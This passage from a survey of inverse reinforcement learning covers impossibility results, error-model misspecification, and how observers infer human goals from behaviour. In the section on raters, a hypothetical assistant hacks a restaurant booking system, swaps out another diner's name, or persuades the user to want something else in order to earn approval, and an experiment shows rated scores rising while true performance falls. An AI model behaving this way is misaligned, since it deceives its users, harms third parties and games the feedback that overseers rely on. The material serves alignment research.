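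The environments have to differ enough. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2024 showing that, with limited data, the error in the inferred rewards depends on the angles between the environments' rules, which measure how differently actions lead to results in each. An observer learns little more from two nearly identical sets of rules than from one. Prior knowledge of the reward function may not help much, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that such knowledge leaves its analysis largely unchanged.

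Observing a player in new environments cannot distinguish him from his negated counterpart. The equation −p(−R) = p(R) holds under any rules, so both players would change their behaviour in the same way when the captured knight came back. A questionnaire cannot distinguish them either, because a complete policy includes everything the person would say, and the Kasparov who hates winning also says that he loves it. To learn his goals from his answers, the observer must assume that he tells the truth about what he wants.

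A similar limit applies to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, including what it thinks causes what. The paper also gives bounds on how the agent could behave in new conditions, given its past behaviour. These bounds help predict an agent, but even a perfect prediction would only add entries to Christiano's table.

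### Fast and competent planners

Human brains are finite, so an observer might prefer explanations that would also run quickly. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner checks the reward of every legal move before choosing one, and each check runs the whole policy. With 30 legal moves, the planner runs the policy 30 times, though a single run would be enough to choose the move.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that add running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent pair still has low complexity under these measures, because it runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair does too if its planner can read the reward function's code, detect that it only wraps a policy, and run that policy directly. Letting planners read the code changes the original set-up slightly, but the indifferent pair doesn't need this change,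 so penalising running time isn't enough to make Occam's razor work.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has an extremely simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair for the games Kasparov plays as White and the greedy pair for those he plays as Black.

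Requiring competence is more promising. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed that the person's policy should do much better than random at achieving the supposed goal, and that the planner should be quick to compute. In the three-move example, a random move wins 35 per cent of the time on average. A player who chooses A seven times in ten and B the other three wins 66 per cent of the time, so he is competent if his goal is to win but not if it is to lose. The competence requirement therefore excludes the hypothesis that Kasparov hates winning. It also excludes the indifferent pair, because nobody can do better than random when every outcome is worth the same.

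The test doesn't exclude the greedy pair, which gets a perfect score. The commenter therefore suggested also requiring the reward function to be simple, but then noticed that this tends to find goals that are only means to an end. For example, a chess player who takes the knight every time wins 10 per cent of these games, which is worse than random, so by this record he isn't competent at winning. He is perfectly competent at collecting pieces, which is a simple goal, so the observer would conclude that he wants knights. Seeing him choose checkmate over taking a piece would correct this, but the observer would then have to look for the next simple goal that fits.

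Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, with at most one bit of information. The assumption that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out most of his original examples. Many other reward functions remain, and he thinks a large number of them are simpler than the true one. An observer that added facts until only the true reward function remained would in effect have written it by hand.

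His critic reasonably replied that one ordinary fact can eliminate a great many candidate reward functions at once. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich could have stabbed himself instead, so any reward function that prefers the stabbing looks wrong. An assistant may not need to find the exact reward function if the remaining ones are mostly harmless. The two did not settle how many such facts would be enough. But making the sandwich is evidence against the reward functions that prefer stabbing only if the observer assumes that the person wasn't trying to stab himself and failing, which is an assumption about his competence.

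Assuming competence can also be a mistake. Another participant in the same discussion imagined that, for reasons nobody yet understands, human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An observer that assumed people are better than random at getting what they want would have to infer that they want this future.

Later work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, described in an earlier section, assumes only that a learner has no regret in the long run. This is enough to identify the learner's best action, but nothing more. The assumption rules out a player who acts against its own goals forever. When there are several situations, the observer can guess that the last action it saw in each one is the best. The observer's total loss is then at most the learner's loss plus one for each situation.

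This guarantee holds without any theory of how people go wrong. It is much less useful in chess, where almost every middlegame position is new and the observer has no last action to copy. It also doesn't cover the resignation in game 2, because a player who never stops making a mistake doesn't satisfy the assumption.

Economists have made similarly limited progress. Rawat and Rust (2026) still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on telling whether people choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they hold irrational beliefs. They cite a 2025 analysis of laboratory experiments that traced subjects' bad choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. Such an analysis can separate the two causes because the experimenters know what the subjects are paid to achieve.

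### Why people agree about each other's goals

The theorem may still matter in practice, even though people infer each other's goals all the time and often reach the same conclusions. For example, nobody who watched Kasparov in 1997 thought that he hated winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw the opposite conclusion. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We already use many of them when we say that we could tell what Alice the poker player wants by watching her in other games.

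The argument explains why people can do something that the theorem seems to forbid, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. Two observers with the same mistaken idea of rationality would agree just as readily. One reader of Armstrong's post also pointed out that people mostly read each other well within groups of similar people, and much less well outside them. Thoughtful people disagree about the smoker who says she wants to stop, even though everyone agrees about the grandmaster who resigned a drawn game.

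How much this ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers remarked that existing IRL methods perform well enough despite it, which is true for many tasks. Rawat and Rust report that models of this kind can accurately predict people's responses to new conditions when the models' assumptions are at least approximately right. If an assistant only has to drive as well as the person it learned from, even the greedy pair is good enough, because it leads the assistant to copy the person's behaviour.

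The ambiguity matters when the assistant has to correct someone. The player who wants to win and his counterpart who hates winning have the same record, so an assistant that wants to improve on that record must choose between playing A and giving away the queen. A human coach would choose A without noticing the choice. A machine will do the same only if someone has built in the coach's assumptions or given it a way to acquire them.

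## How much damage a wrong error model does

A coach's assumptions about a player are never exactly right, and neither are those a programmer builds into a machine. This would hardly matter if a slightly wrong error model led only to slightly wrong conclusions, because every improvement in the model would then bring the observer closer to knowing what people want. Researchers have proved some theorems that support this hope and others that undermine it. The results differ mainly in which reward functions the observer considers and how it measures its mistakes.

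### What an observer can misunderstand

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer can misjudge which actions are available, as well as how people choose between them. If it thinks a chess player could have castled, when he had lost that right by moving his king earlier, it may infer that he likes leaving his king exposed. With video recordings, the observer must also decide what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, a program that labels the blow as a choice will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values.

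The observer can also misjudge what people know or remember. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them, an observer that assumes perfect memory may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference.

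Long-term plans cause a further problem, because people don't want most of the steps for their own sake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. An observer that understands the goal could predict all of them, but if it makes two mistakes, it predicts only 98 per cent and scores worse.

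### Why a good fit can hide the fault

Scoring the observers by the probabilities they assign doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 99 per cent every day. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The second observer understands the goal but slightly underestimates the person's patience. If it gives each day's actual choice a probability of 94 per cent, it gives the whole record 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The first observer scores higher despite having the wrong goal, and the second would need at least 94.6 per cent a day to beat it.

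Steinhardt and Evans accept the objection that an observer that understands the goal should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they warn that this understanding may barely improve a model's predictive score, as happened in the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models that used trees. Understanding the structure mattered mostly in rare cases, which had little effect on the score.

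The mistake shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the observer who thinks the person loves boring tasks will wrongly predict that the person will ignore it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching someone who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. The observer assumed that people choose the best option apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the person didn't care about the paper. When they wrote it, the observer inferred that their choices had been noisy all along, and its estimate of how much they cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second observer, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that they didn't care.

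### Which mistakes leave the inferred goal usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes an observer can afford. They assume that it has seen the person's whole policy and picks a reward function that reproduces this policy under its own error model:

f(inferred reward) = g(true reward).

Here f is the planner the observer assumes, and g is the person's real planner. If f and g differ, the error model is misspecified.

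An inferred reward function can be "usable" in two senses. Under the weaker standard, it must have the same best policies as the true reward function, which is enough for an assistant that can find the best policy. Under the stricter standard, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. An assistant that can't find the best policy needs this because it has to choose among inferior ones. For example, an observer that values moves A, B and C at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.10 is right that A is best, but if its assistant overlooks A, it will choose C over B and give away the queen.

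The table gives the conditions for the three most common error models. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, people earn a bonus for being unpredictable.

| Observer assumes | Best policies are right if | Whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Perfect choice | The model is exactly right | Never |
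| Maximum causal entropy | The person acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |

The Boltzmann rule does well by the weaker standard. Suppose a player values move A 0.80 more than move B, and chooses A 50 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 5 per cent. An observer that assumes β = 2 will infer a difference between A and B of only ½ × ln(50/45) = 0.05, but will still identify A as the best move.

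Systematic errors violate the condition. The player with the short search takes the knight (move B) more often than he plays A, so the observer wrongly infers that B is best and becomes more certain the longer it watches.

The theorem that a wrong β does no harm covers a person who follows the Boltzmann rule, but with a different β from the one the observer assumes. The wrong β then only rescales the inferred rewards. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example, where β made a large difference to the odds after a single move B, because that player misjudged the moves and so didn't follow the rule with any β.

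Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the person's actions affect the world. In a summary on AIhub, they call the first result somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. They had expected a nearly correct rate to give a nearly correct reward function.

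### Small mistakes and large distances

Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that expectation in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and found it was wrong. They replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites.

For a single choice, we can calculate the distance between two reward functions by subtracting each function's average from its values, rescaling the results so that their squares add up to 1, and halving the straight-line distance between them. In the three-move example, the distance between wanting to win and wanting to lose is 1. The reward function that a Boltzmann observer infers from the player with the short search (0.60, 0.85 and 0.05 for A, B and C) is 0.61 away from the true one.

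By this measure, the Boltzmann model keeps the observer's error small only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann chooser with slightly different wants. The model is continuous, meaning that small changes in what someone wants cause only small changes in what they do. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous error model can guarantee any distance below 1 if the person's policy can differ even slightly from the predicted one.

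This can happen when a player hardly cares about the result. Suppose β = 2 and winning is worth 0.01 to him. He then plays A 33.7 per cent of the time. If losing were worth 0.01 instead, he would play A 33.0 per cent of the time. The two goals are opposites, but a tiny change in his behaviour could make one look like the other.

Choices alone can't distinguish a player who hardly cares about the outcome from one who cares a great deal but chooses very carelessly. An assistant that got the player's goal backwards would do serious harm to the second player, though the same mistake might be harmless to the first.

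Mistakes about discounting can be just as damaging. Suppose a player values a reward one move later at 98 per cent of its full value, but the observer assumes 99 per cent. The observer could infer a reward function that gives him a reward of 990 for reaching a certain position and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next move. At the assumed rate, the later penalty counts for 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the two cancel and the observer could not rule them out from any behaviour. At his real rate, the penalty counts for only 980, so under this reward function visiting the position is worth 10 to him, ten times as much as a win worth 1.

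If the two rates were closer, larger payments would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about how actions affect the world, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

These theorems describe the worst case. An observer that considered only sensible reward functions would never infer that a chess player receives a reward of 990 for visiting a particular position. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function. They conclude that people should use IRL cautiously and check the reward functions it produces.

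### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report both a worst-case result and an encouraging one. Their observer has a limited set of candidate reward functions, which differ in one or more parameters θ, and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

The negative result applies when actions vary continuously. Suppose someone sets a slider between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means that they prefer settings further to the right. The observer assumes that they follow the Boltzmann rule. Their θ is close to 0, and they follow the rule except that they enormously overvalue a tiny region at the far right. If this region is narrow enough, their policy hardly differs from the one the observer assumes. But if the only recorded choice falls inside it, the observer infers a θ close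 to 1.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a bias is possible for any set of recorded actions and any error model, even with an arbitrarily small difference in policy. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record.

Their positive result requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the real and the assumed policies meet this condition, then

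average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence measures how badly the observer's model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the situations the person reaches. Halving it halves the largest possible average error. The constant c is larger when the choices depend more sharply on θ.

The chess player with the short search meets the condition over any limited range of θ. Let θ be the strength of his wish to win, where 1 is the true value, 0 is indifference and a negative number is a wish to lose. He follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, using the chances as they look to him. The observer begins with the true chances and gradually corrects its model towards his view. After many observed choices, it infers the following:

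| How far the observer has corrected its model | Inferred wish to win |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.04 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.25 |
| Halfway | 0.62 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.10 |
| Completely | 1.00 |

The uncorrected observer thinks he hardly cares about the result. Each correction brings the estimate closer to the truth, although it overshoots slightly before the end.

Hong and colleagues also found that a small error in the model of behaviour caused only a small error in the inferred reward in each of their simulations. In small grid worlds, a walker could stop at a nearby reward or take a dangerous route to a larger one. Some simulated walkers underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In versions of the Lunar Lander game, the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. Some simulated players misjudged the thrusters,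 and others were still learning.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group, then moved the observer's error model step by step from near-perfect play towards this program. The inferred landing site became steadily more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the inference.

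This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the observer had only one number to infer and improved its model by mixing in the correct answer. Real researchers don't know the correct answer, so a change they think is an improvement may not be one.

Skalse and Abate criticise the positive result on other grounds. It assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. It also measures error by the ordinary distance between parameters, which can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the goal the same, while a very weak wish to win and a very weak wish to lose have similar parameters. They add that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task where it fails, because moving up is the best choice for low and high values of θ but not for those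 in between.

Both sets of theorems can be true because they concern different observers. Hong and colleagues prove that when the observer chooses from a narrow family of goals, its error grows at most in proportion to its mistake about discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that any such mistake can be disastrous when the observer may choose any reward function, including one with absurd hidden rewards. A designer who has good reason to trust a narrow family can expect better error models to help. It is much harder to know that the family contains the right answer when inferring something as broad as human values.

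### How irrational people can reveal more

Irrationality can also make the observer's work easier. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found, contrary to their expectations, that perfectly rational people are often not the easiest to learn from.

In the three-move example, suppose two players want to win, but one also enjoys sacrifices, so that giving up a bishop with move A is worth an extra 0.30 to him. If both see the true chances of winning and choose perfectly, both play A, and the observer can't tell them apart. Now suppose both search only a few moves ahead. The ordinary player rates A at 0.60 and B at 0.85, so he plays B and takes the knight. The one who enjoys sacrifices rates A at 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, so he plays A. An observer that knows how far they search can tell from a single move whether a player enjoys sacrifices.

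Random errors can also be informative. A perfect player always chooses the better of two moves, whether it is better by 0.10 or by 0.80. A Boltzmann player with β = 2 chooses it 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 83 per cent in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, perfect choices reveal nothing about the reward function while Boltzmann choices identify it completely.

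The experiments used simulated people, because nobody can assign a real person one particular bias or know for certain what that person wants. Each bias came from changing one part of the standard equation for planning ahead. The simulated people could choose noisily, overestimate their control over events, be too optimistic or pessimistic, feel losses more strongly than gains, remember only the most intense moment, or neglect the future in several ways.

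The first test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions and knew the person's exact bias and its strength. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one strength led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, and optimism worked best. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias, so this doesn't mean that a typical optimist's preferences are easier to infer than a rational person's.

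They then simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. *Log loss* measures how little probability the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. Giving all four functions equal probability results in a log loss of 1.386. The other columns come from a second inference method. They show how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones, and how well a car following the inferred rewards would do. The best score on both is 1.

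| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Match with true rewards | Score when followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because this driver merged in much the same way under all four reward functions. The short-sighted drivers merged too, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

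These advantages depend on the observer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues replaced it with a Boltzmann model, the inferences became so poor that in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted walker went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to notice. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

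However, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than the Boltzmann observer in many cases. Two observers that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better. This matches the results of Hong and colleagues and suggests that researchers should find out which systematic errors people make before trying to measure them precisely. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work with people who have many biases at once.

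### Language models as observers

When someone asks a language model what another person probably wants, the model acts as an observer, and its error model is whatever it learned about people in training. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the error models of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 by comparing their predictions with a large dataset of human decisions.

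The models made people look more rational than they are, both when simulating people and when predicting their choices. The models' answers were closer to *expected value theory*, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff. Someone who follows this theory would always turn down a certain $45 for an even chance of $100, because the gamble is worth $50 on average. Many people would take the $45. An observer that expects them to gamble then has to invent a reason for their choice, such as a moral objection to gambling.

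In the second half of the study, Liu and colleagues compared the inferences that models and people drew from someone else's decisions, and the two agreed closely. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices, so the models had apparently learned how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave. Several earlier experiments judged a program by whether it agreed with human observers, and such a test can't detect an error that those observers share.

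These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The most direct evidence that the problem has lasted is weak, because it comes second-hand from a news story. In *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, Priyadarshini reports a study in which AI models misjudged how people behave in strategic situations because they expected people to be more rational than they are.

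Most of the later research measures how language models themselves choose. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that their choices broadly fit the standard theory of rational choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning before answering moved models closer to maximising value, with little of the human aversion to losses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also concludes that models make choices consistent with maximising utility, but reach them differently from people.

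By contrast, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found human-like biases about gains and losses, which varied with the subject of the question, such as military matters or careers. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

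None of this shows whether newer models still overestimate other people. A model that makes perfect choices itself could still predict human mistakes well, just as a good chess coach can predict a beginner's blunders. Repeating Liu and colleagues' test on current models would answer the question directly.

### Raters who can't see everything

Companies that train language models on human ratings also rely on an error model, usually the Boltzmann rule for two options. Anca Dragan, who worked on the studies by Hong and Chan, argued in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), that this training can go wrong because people often give feedback that doesn't match what they want. She attributed this partly to irrationality and partly to people seeing only some of what the system did.

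In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, though they would have objected if they had known how the assistant got it. Alternatively, the assistant persuades the user to want a different restaurant and gets a thumbs up for that. Raters may also prefer a convincing answer to a correct one when they don't know the facts. Someone with an addiction may reward an assistant for feeding the addiction, even if they would rather quit.

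Dragan also described an experiment on tasks where the researchers knew the true reward. As training on human feedback continued, evaluators rated the system more highly while its actual performance got worse.

One remedy is for the system to stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on one reward function. Dragan thinks this helps when the system has too little data to determine whether, say, a little persuasion is good but a lot is bad. She warned that it doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased.

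In the booking example, suppose a system starts with odds of 999 to 1 that users disapprove of stolen reservations. It assumes that raters see everything and press the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. Each thumbs up is therefore four times as likely if users approve, and each thumbs down four times as likely if they disapprove. After nine thumbs up and one thumbs down, the evidence favours approval by 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, and the system ends with odds of about 66 to 1 that users want it to steal reservations. It was uncertain throughout and updated its beliefs correctly, but its error model left out the possibility that raters miss nine hacks out of ten.

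## Assumptions and further evidence that narrow the answer

The system in the restaurant example used a fixed error model, so it could not learn from any amount of feedback that raters were missing its hacks. An observer could instead try to learn how people err. The impossibility theorem shows that the observer can't do this from behaviour alone, but it can add assumptions, tasks whose goals it already knows, or people's own accounts of their choices. Each addition rules out some wrong explanations but requires the observer to take something for granted.

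### Learning how someone errs

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer that allows only for random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer that assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

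To avoid choosing a bias in advance, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. It takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and produces a policy. They used it in two ways. The first requires some tasks with known goals:

1. Give the network the known goals and adjust it until it reproduces what the person did.
2. Freeze the network.
3. In the other tasks, adjust the reward function until the network reproduces the person's behaviour there.

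The second method needs no known goals but assumes that the person chooses nearly perfectly:

1. Simulate perfect agents with random goals and train the network to copy them.
2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Because the network starts close to perfect planning, it is unlikely to end up as a planner that does the opposite of what the person wants. Both methods also assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because someone who always pursues the reverse of their goals is also consistent.

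The researchers tested the methods on simulated walkers in a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers discounted future rewards hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. Others were short-sighted, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them. These five types and an unbiased walker each had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Each method had 8,000 records of behaviour, and the first method also had the goals for 7,000 of them. The researchers then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

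| What the observer does | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learns the errors from known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns them from a near-perfect start | 86.4% |
| Learns them with neither | 2.6% |

Learning the errors helped mainly when the walkers were noisy. Without noise, the observer that assumed perfect choice did about as well as the learning methods. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, which is most of what a perfect planner needs to know. With noise, assuming perfect choice could give much worse results. For the noisy overconfident walker, it led to only 7 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 79 per cent for the method with known goals.

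The researchers also moved the walls and checked how well each method predicted the walkers' next steps. These are the results for the unbiased walker without noise:

| Method | Steps predicted | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network with neither addition | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network with a near-perfect start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning program, with no network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

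The method that predicted steps most accurately learned almost nothing about the goal, while the least accurate method learned nearly all of it. Predicting the exact step is difficult because several steps were often equally good. Even so, an engineer who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have ended up with useless inferred rewards.

The exact program's score also shows how much the network loses by planning only approximately. The researchers conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for the walkers without noise, but the exact program averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve walkers, apparently because it modelled their choices as almost perfect.

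Shah and his coauthors acknowledge that they tested only simple simulations, and that assuming people plan the same way across tasks is very strong, since people have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah added that he couldn't state this assumption formally, because someone who plans differently in different environments still technically has a single planner. The method therefore relies on neural networks' tendency to find simple patterns. Shah was also surprised that knowing people's goals in some tasks helped only slightly more than initially assuming that they plan almost perfectly. He had expected a much larger difference. He doubted that the method would matter for aligning very advanced AI.

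Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that an observer can't be sure of learning the right biases unless something limits the kinds of error it considers. They suggest using resource rationality as the limit, which favours errors that come from using limited thinking time sensibly. They argue that this may avoid the problem that defeats a preference for simple explanations. Under this assumption, it would be less plausible that Kasparov hates winning, because he would have to spend enormous effort finding good moves that he doesn't want.

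### From rated games to doubtful ones

Chess provides many tasks with a known goal. Each result in a rated game changes a player's public rating, so an observer can presume that nearly everyone in these games wants to win. The observer can learn what errors a player makes in them, then use that knowledge to interpret games in which the player's aim is in doubt.

Suppose a player has met positions like the three-move example 1,000 times in rated games. He gave up the bishop for a winning attack (A) 335 times, took the knight (B) 553 times and gave away his queen (C) 112 times. The observer assumes that he wanted to win and that β = 2. These shares then imply that B looks better to him than A by 0.25, as with the earlier player who never learns why taking the knight loses. B is actually worse than A by 0.80.

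He then takes the knight in a game that someone has bet heavily on. If he misjudges the moves as he did before, he takes the knight 55 per cent of the time when he wants to win and 13 per cent of the time when he wants to lose. The capture raises the odds that he wants to win from 99 to 1 to about 416 to 1. An observer that assumed he knew the true chances would instead have lowered the odds to 33 to 1.

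The 13 per cent figure assumes that he misjudges moves the same way when trying to lose, and his rated games contain no evidence about that. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their walkers many goals, so the network could learn how behaviour changes with the goal. The chess observer would need similar data, such as training games in which a coach asks the player to lose or aim for a draw.

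Experimenters can also set a goal by paying people to reach it. Filan described a design from economics that pays people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one, however much the person cares about money. An experimenter could pay two tickets for a win and one for a draw, and would then know how the player values each result. This works only if people treat probabilities consistently, but they tend to misjudge very high and very low ones.

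Applying the learned errors to new games fails when the player's way of choosing moves changes along with his possible motive. Suppose the rated games were fast and the game with the bet is slow. The player now has time to see the true chances, so his capture should lower the odds to 33 to 1. An observer using the errors from his fast games would still raise them to 416 to 1 and see no sign of a mistake, because the capture is a common move in its model. An observer could make the opposite mistake with a parent who plays carefully in tournaments and carelessly at home. If it relied on the tournament record, it could take the parent's inattention for a deliberate attempt to let the child win. The observer could guard against both mistakes by checking its model on slow games, or games at home, in which it knows that the player wants to win.

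### Treating regret as a sign of error

When the observer has no tasks with known goals, it can use a normative assumption instead. For example, Armstrong has suggested treating expressed regret as a sign of error. If someone later says they should have chosen differently, the observer counts the choice as a mistake and ranks the other option higher.

Suppose the player takes the knight, loses, and says that he should have given up the bishop. Under this assumption, A is better than B by his own reward function. This rules out the explanations that he is indifferent, that he always does exactly what he wants, and that he hates winning. It doesn't rule out the explanation that every move he makes is a mistake. To rule that out, the observer must also assume that people are usually right about the choices they don't regret.

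People can regret only the mistakes they notice. An observer could still conclude that the player wanted to make every move he didn't later complain about. An assistant relying on that conclusion would copy every mistake he had overlooked.

People also regret good decisions that turn out badly. Alice the poker player may wish she had folded her full house when Bob shows the only hand that beats it, even though the odds favoured calling. Regret is also easy to fake. Suppose honest players express regret after 90 per cent of such losses, and bribed players after 80 per cent. An expression of regret then multiplies the odds of honesty over bribery by only about 1.1. If, in private messages to a friend, honest players still express regret 90 per cent of the time but bribed players do so only 5 per cent of the time, regret expressed there multiplies those odds by 18.

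Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining the reasoning behind a choice. They write two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident play and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call Bob's bet, but Alice is trying to win money if she follows the first and to lose it to him if she follows the second. The observer can tell the programs apart only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. Human brains have no named variables, so an observer would need further assumptions to interpret one.

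### The assumptions people share

People make normative assumptions about each other all the time. In his interview, Shah gave the example of someone who eats cake although, on reflection, they would rather live a long and healthy life. Filan objected that one slice of cake is weak evidence of indifference to a long life, especially if the same person wears a seat belt. Shah replied that an observer that assumed people choose perfectly would infer that this person wants to avoid violent accidents but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

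An observer can always keep the assumption of perfect choice by drawing finer distinctions of this kind. It could conclude, for example, that a chess player wants to win except in positions where the winning move is a quiet sacrifice. Most people would find both explanations absurd because they expect wants to be fairly general. Someone who cares about staying alive should care about it whatever the cause of death. This expectation is reasonable, but it is an assumption about what people want that the person's choices don't prove.

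In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp report experiments that reveal more exactly what human observers assume. They showed 85 students 47 imaginary choices. One group saw choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. The other group saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated a particular shock.

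The researchers compared these rankings with those from a model that adds up the values of the items in each option, assumes the Boltzmann rule and applies Bayes' rule. The model's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human ranking for the sweets and 0.90 for the shocks. A simpler calculation, based only on how likely the choice would be if the person liked that sweet best, had a correlation of −0.51 for the sweets. It leaves out other explanations for a choice, which the participants took into account. For example, if only one bag was on offer, the choice reveals nothing about the person's tastes.

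In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone chose perfectly. For example, a perfect chooser who picks the same bag twice reveals no more than one who picks it once. The participants still treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference. This makes sense if people sometimes choose at random or for hidden reasons, but the same assumption led an observer to treat five captures of the knight as growing evidence of a wish to lose.

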